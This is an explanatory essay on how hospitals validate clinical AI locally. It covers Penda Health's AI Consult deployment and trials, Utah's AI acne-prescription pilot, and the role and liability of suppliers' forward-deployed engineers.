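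The same hospitals were adopting general models quickly. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% had a language model built into their patient records in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add one within a year. Among hospitals with predictive models, 46.7% carried out all three kinds of check on most or all of their models, and 32.6% carried out none of the three on that many.

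About 40% of the most thorough hospitals already had a language model, compared with 61% of hospitals that did only one kind of check, 55% of those that did two, and 28% of those that did none. Careful hospitals may take longer to decide, but the low rate among hospitals that did no checks means the survey doesn't show that less careful hospitals generally adopt sooner. The survey's questions about testing covered only predictive models, which are easier to test because a hospital can compare a risk score with what later happened to the patient, whereas someone has to read and judge a language model's advice.

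Nong told Tradeoffs (2025) that she wanted policymakers to help hospitals with fewer resources obtain and evaluate AI tools. Money would help, but small hospitals also have fewer patients to test the tools on.

### What local validation involves

The details depend on the system, but a hospital that wanted to validate an antibiotic assistant would go through roughly these steps:

1. Staff write down who will use the assistant, for which patients, and which errors would be harmful.
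2. They collect recent cases from their own wards, with extra cases from high-risk groups such as patients with failing kidneys.
3. Specialists who haven't seen the assistant's answers decide what good advice would have been.
4. Staff run the assistant on the cases and count its errors, both overall and for each group of patients.
5. They connect it to live records but hide its advice from doctors. This "shadow mode" can expose missing data and slow connections that a tidy set of old cases would not.
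6. A few teams start using it, while someone watches how they respond to its advice and finds out what happens to their patients.
7. The hospital keeps measuring, and repeats the earlier steps when the model, the instructions or the hospital's own routines change.

Published tools can help with parts of this. For example, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) presents a checklist and tries it on models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days.

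The number of cases limits what a test can establish. If an assistant makes no harmful errors in n cases, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/n, by a standard rule of thumb. A hospital that finds no harmful errors in 100 cases can rule out a rate much above 3%. If only 30 of those cases involve patients with weakened immune systems, the hospital can rule out a rate above about 10% for them, but not a lower one. A small hospital might need years to see enough such patients. It could use cases from elsewhere to test the assistant's medical judgment, but those cases wouldn't test the assistant's connection to the hospital's own laboratory.

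Schools have one advantage because they already give exams. A school district could let half its classes practise with an AI tutor and then compare all the pupils on an exam taken without it, as in the Turkish experiment. It would need a good number of classes, since with only two, the difference between the teachers might affect the results more than the tutor does. It should also run the test for more than a year if it can, since the algebra tutor RAND tested showed a benefit only in the second year.

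### AI Consult at Penda Health in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has followed most of these steps with a general model. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' work.

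Penda had already tried something close to an expert system in 2019 and 2020, when it put decision trees for some common conditions into its patient records. Within a year, adherence to the guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though Penda was making other improvements at the same time. The decision trees worked well where they applied, but the officers saw far more kinds of patient than the trees covered.

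The first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, gave advice when an officer clicked a button. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 that had enough information to judge. By the rule of thumb above, harmful advice could still have occurred in up to 3% of cases, or 12,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. The more obvious problem was that officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice.

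The second version ran automatically whenever an officer finished part of the patient's record. A green mark meant no concerns, a yellow mark came with advice, and the officer had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Penda's quality team wrote instructions for the model that included Kenyan guidelines and facts about Penda's clinics.

Much of the remaining work concerned how a visit runs. Penda first considered checking the record when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, officers had usually explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check earlier. The model also gave too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories. The alerts were medically reasonable, but officers in a busy clinic could not have taken such complete histories, so Penda relaxed the standard. After officers complained,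 the team stopped the model from recommending tests that the clinics didn't have.

Penda's staff also watched officers at every clinic, which the builders of expert systems rarely did, according to Forsythe. They found that when many people used the tool at once, it became so slow that its advice arrived too late. Engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds.

### What changed when Penda coached its staff

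From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. From March onwards, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that the doctors on the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The panel's standard was evidently strict, and two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

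Results had been much weaker in February, when officers had received some initial training but no coaching, and a large share of them left red alerts unresolved. In March, Penda appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to help the others. It told each officer how often they left alerts unresolved and how they compared with their peers. It also coached officers to write their notes during the visit, since some had been finishing them after the patient went to collect their medicine.

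| Measure | February, before coaching | March and April, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in errors of history-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6% | 16% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4% | 13% |
| Visits that ended with a red alert unresolved | 35–40% at the start | Fell to about 20% |

Among officers without the tool, the share of visits that would have ended with a red alert stayed at about 40%. Penda measured this by running the tool in the background without showing them its alerts. The February reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance.

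The same model, with the same medical knowledge, did much more good once people had learned to work with it. We can't attribute all of the improvement to coaching, because by March the software was also faster and the officers had had a month to get used to it.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The tool prompted officers to write longer notes, and the panel judged the care only from the notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16 minutes compared with 13. OpenAI funded the study, recruited the panel and took part in the analysis. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those seen with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

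Two patients died after the tool raised alerts that staff could not see or may have missed. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable. A young adult with chest pain saw an officer who did not have the tool. Running in shadow mode, it had flagged the need for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but nobody at the clinic could see this. An infant with low oxygen saw an officer who did have the tool, but this was early in February, when red alerts did not always appear. The model recommended oxygen, and it is unclear whether the officer saw the alert. A hospital that uses shadow mode should decide beforehand whether somebody will look at the most serious alerts, even if that makes the comparison less clean.

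### The later trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to test whether patients did better when their officers had AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

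The trial found no clear benefit to patients. A small benefit remains possible, but a large one is unlikely, since the best case consistent with the data was about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the officer does, so a tool can do little to improve the result. One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that an alert had led her to refer a baby with a heart defect whom she would otherwise have sent home. A 14-day count of treatment failures would probably miss a case like that, but one story can't show how often such cases occur.

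Experts again rated the officers' diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when the officers had the tool. The experts also reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice completely in only about a fifth of these cases. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified, presumably because most of the advice was good.

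Penda added no incentives to use the tool during this trial. Agweyu and colleagues regard this as a fair picture of ordinary use, but accept that inconsistent use may have hidden some of the benefit. It is still unknown whether coaching like that Penda tried in March would have helped patients recover.

AI Consult cost about four cents per patient in model fees. That excludes the cost of the people who wrote the instructions, watched the officers and reviewed the alerts. Penda already had electronic records, a quality team and years of experience with decision support, so a clinic without these would have to spend much more.

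### Utah's acne prescriptions

At Penda an officer made every decision, whereas Utah is testing how far a doctor's involvement can be reduced. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added two other pilots at the same time, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

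Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review for the acne service, which starts at $4.99 a month:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This limit probably protects patients more than the stages do, because a wrong cream is usually less dangerous than a wrong pill.

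The stages are good at finding common errors but can miss rare ones. Suppose the system makes a certain serious mistake with one patient in 1,000. The chance of it occurring at least once is about 10% in the first 100 patients and about 39% in the first 500, so the physician would more likely than not reach the weekly samples without having seen it. Those 500 cases would also be weaker evidence about the system if the company then changed the model.

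Some errors would get past a physician who reviewed every case. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant and the system doesn't ask, the record will look normal. A reviewer who called a few patients each week would learn more about such errors than one who only read the records.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for Nolla for twelve months and states that this is not an endorsement. Patients who are physically harmed keep their legal remedies, except where the agreement grants relief. The pilot lets Utah gather evidence before it changes the rules for everyone. Acne is a sensible place to start, but good results there would be weak evidence about antibiotics for a patient with sepsis.

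### Engineers from the supplier

Penda's own quality team and the company that supplied its patient records did most of the work of adapting the model. Many organisations have no such team, and AI suppliers now offer to send one. Its members, called forward-deployed engineers, work for the supplier but build and fit systems inside the customer's organisation. The data company Palantir has worked this way for years.

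In May 2026, OpenAI launched a separate business for this, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion of initial investment (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI controls the company and owns most of it, and the other investors include private equity firms and consultancies such as McKinsey. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, whose customers include Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reports that a second purchase would bring the number of engineers into the hundreds.

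An engagement typically starts with a study of where AI could create the most value for the customer. The customer's managers and operating teams then help choose a few tasks. The engineers work inside the organisation to design, build and test systems for those tasks, and connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls.

OpenAI's competitors have similar plans. Anthropic is building a services company to help mid-sized businesses use Claude, according to Axios. *AWS puts $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business is spending $1 billion on its own unit. Amazon doesn't expect its engineers to know every industry. Its director for this work said partner firms would bring "existing relationships, industry depth and operational reach" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners’ ‘Clear’ Path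 Ahead*). Knowledge of the model and of the customer may therefore still be split between companies.

### Comparison with knowledge engineering

Like a knowledge engineer, a forward-deployed engineer has to learn how other people work and turn that into something a computer can use. Penda's team did the same job within its own organization.

| | Knowledge engineers | Penda's team | Forward-deployed engineers |
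|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they learn from | Specialists, often only one | Clinical officers at every clinic | Managers, operators and front-line staff |
| What they write down | Rules and test cases | Instructions, examples and alert thresholds | Instructions, connections to data, tests and new routines |
| Who keeps the knowledge | The project team | Penda and its software supplier | The customer, the supplier or both, depending on the contract |
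| Who maintains the system | The engineers, while the project lasts | Penda's quality and software teams | Whoever the contract names |

OpenAI's plan to work with front-line staff is better than interviewing one specialist, if the engineers follow it. A nurse can tell them, for example, that nobody checks prescriptions at night. But the engineers meet her only after someone has chosen which tasks to automate, and a study of where AI creates value may not cover where it could do harm.

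MYCIN's engineers had to write down medical knowledge because the program had none. The model now supplies most of that knowledge, so the new engineers can spend their time on the hospital's machines, records and routines. In principle, they are much better placed than their predecessors to capture contextual knowledge.

It is less clear where that knowledge goes afterwards. OpenAI wants the Deployment Company to "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take them to other organisations. If an engineer finds that one hospital stores kidney results under two names, her colleagues could look for the same problem at the next fifty. But they could also carry over a setting that suited only the first hospital, like MYCIN's resistance figure from Stanford. They can avoid this by recording where each setting came from and who confirmed it.

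The customer needs that record too. Suppose the engineer leaves in June and the laboratory replaces a machine in September. If she was the only person who knew how the assistant finds kidney results, the hospital's staff may not realise that the new machine affects it. A hospital that pays for such an engineer should have one of its own employees work beside her, so that the employee can change the system without her.

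### Safety or adoption

The suppliers present this work mainly as a way to increase the use of AI. OpenAI's announcement focuses on value, measurable results and the speed of deployment, though it also mentions reliability and controls. *Amazon launches $1 billion AI-driven FDE initiative, following Anthropic and OpenAI* (Sunil, 2026) likewise describes the aim of Amazon's unit as faster adoption by businesses. The commercial reason, according to Axios, is that suppliers find it harder to win customers on performance alone as the best models become more alike.

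Increasing adoption and improving safety can require the same work. Penda wanted officers to use AI Consult more. When its staff looked into why officers weren't doing so, they found that the alerts were arriving late, a fault they would also have needed to fix for safety reasons alone.

The two aims conflict when the safest decision is not to use the system. An engineer might find that a ward has nobody to check the assistant's advice at night. She could recommend switching it off from midnight to eight, but her employer earns money from use and may judge her by how much the customer adopts. In Widder and Nafus's study, the engineer who watched the videos of garment workers had a team willing to lose the client. A hospital shouldn't count on that, and can protect itself by giving the final decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the project.

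There are also too few engineers to serve most organisations. OpenAI has more than a million business customers, so Tomoro's 150 people would amount to about one for every 6,700. Even a tenfold increase would leave one for every 670. The Deployment Company's investors and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, which gives those businesses an easier route to its engineers than an independent rural hospital has. Anthropic's company for mid-sized businesses may reach somewhat smaller organisations.

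The hospitals that test their models least are therefore unlikely to get much help from suppliers' engineers. They may do better with a shared team, paid for by a state or a group of hospitals, that visits each hospital to test its models. This would cost less than employing a specialist at every hospital, and the team would still see each hospital's records and wards.

### Whether an embedded supplier owes more

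A model maker that has never visited a hospital can say, often truthfully, that it could not have foreseen a local error. That excuse is much weaker once its engineer has spent three months on the wards. If she saw that the intensive care machine used a different name for kidney results, she could have foreseen that the assistant would miss them and fixed the problem.

The moral case for a greater duty is strong, because the supplier chose to learn about the ward and profited from doing so. The rule that Barrett and colleagues propose leads to the same answer. The duty would cover what the supplier's engineers learned and what a careful engineer in their place would have asked about, but it wouldn't extend to a ward they never visited.

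The law may support the same conclusion. Helping with integration can already weaken an American component supplier's defence, and courts generally treat what an employee learns on the job as known to her employer. But the supplier may try to limit its liability by contract, for example by describing its engineers as advisers and leaving every decision to the hospital.

A greater duty could make suppliers less curious. An engineer whose company fears lawsuits might avoid asking about the night shift or writing down the answer. To counter this, the contract can require engineers to report any hazard in writing to a named person at the hospital, even if it is outside their assigned task.

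Without such an arrangement, the visit could make the hospital less safe. Its staff might assume the supplier's engineer had dealt with the second kidney machine, while she assumed that mentioning it in a meeting was enough.
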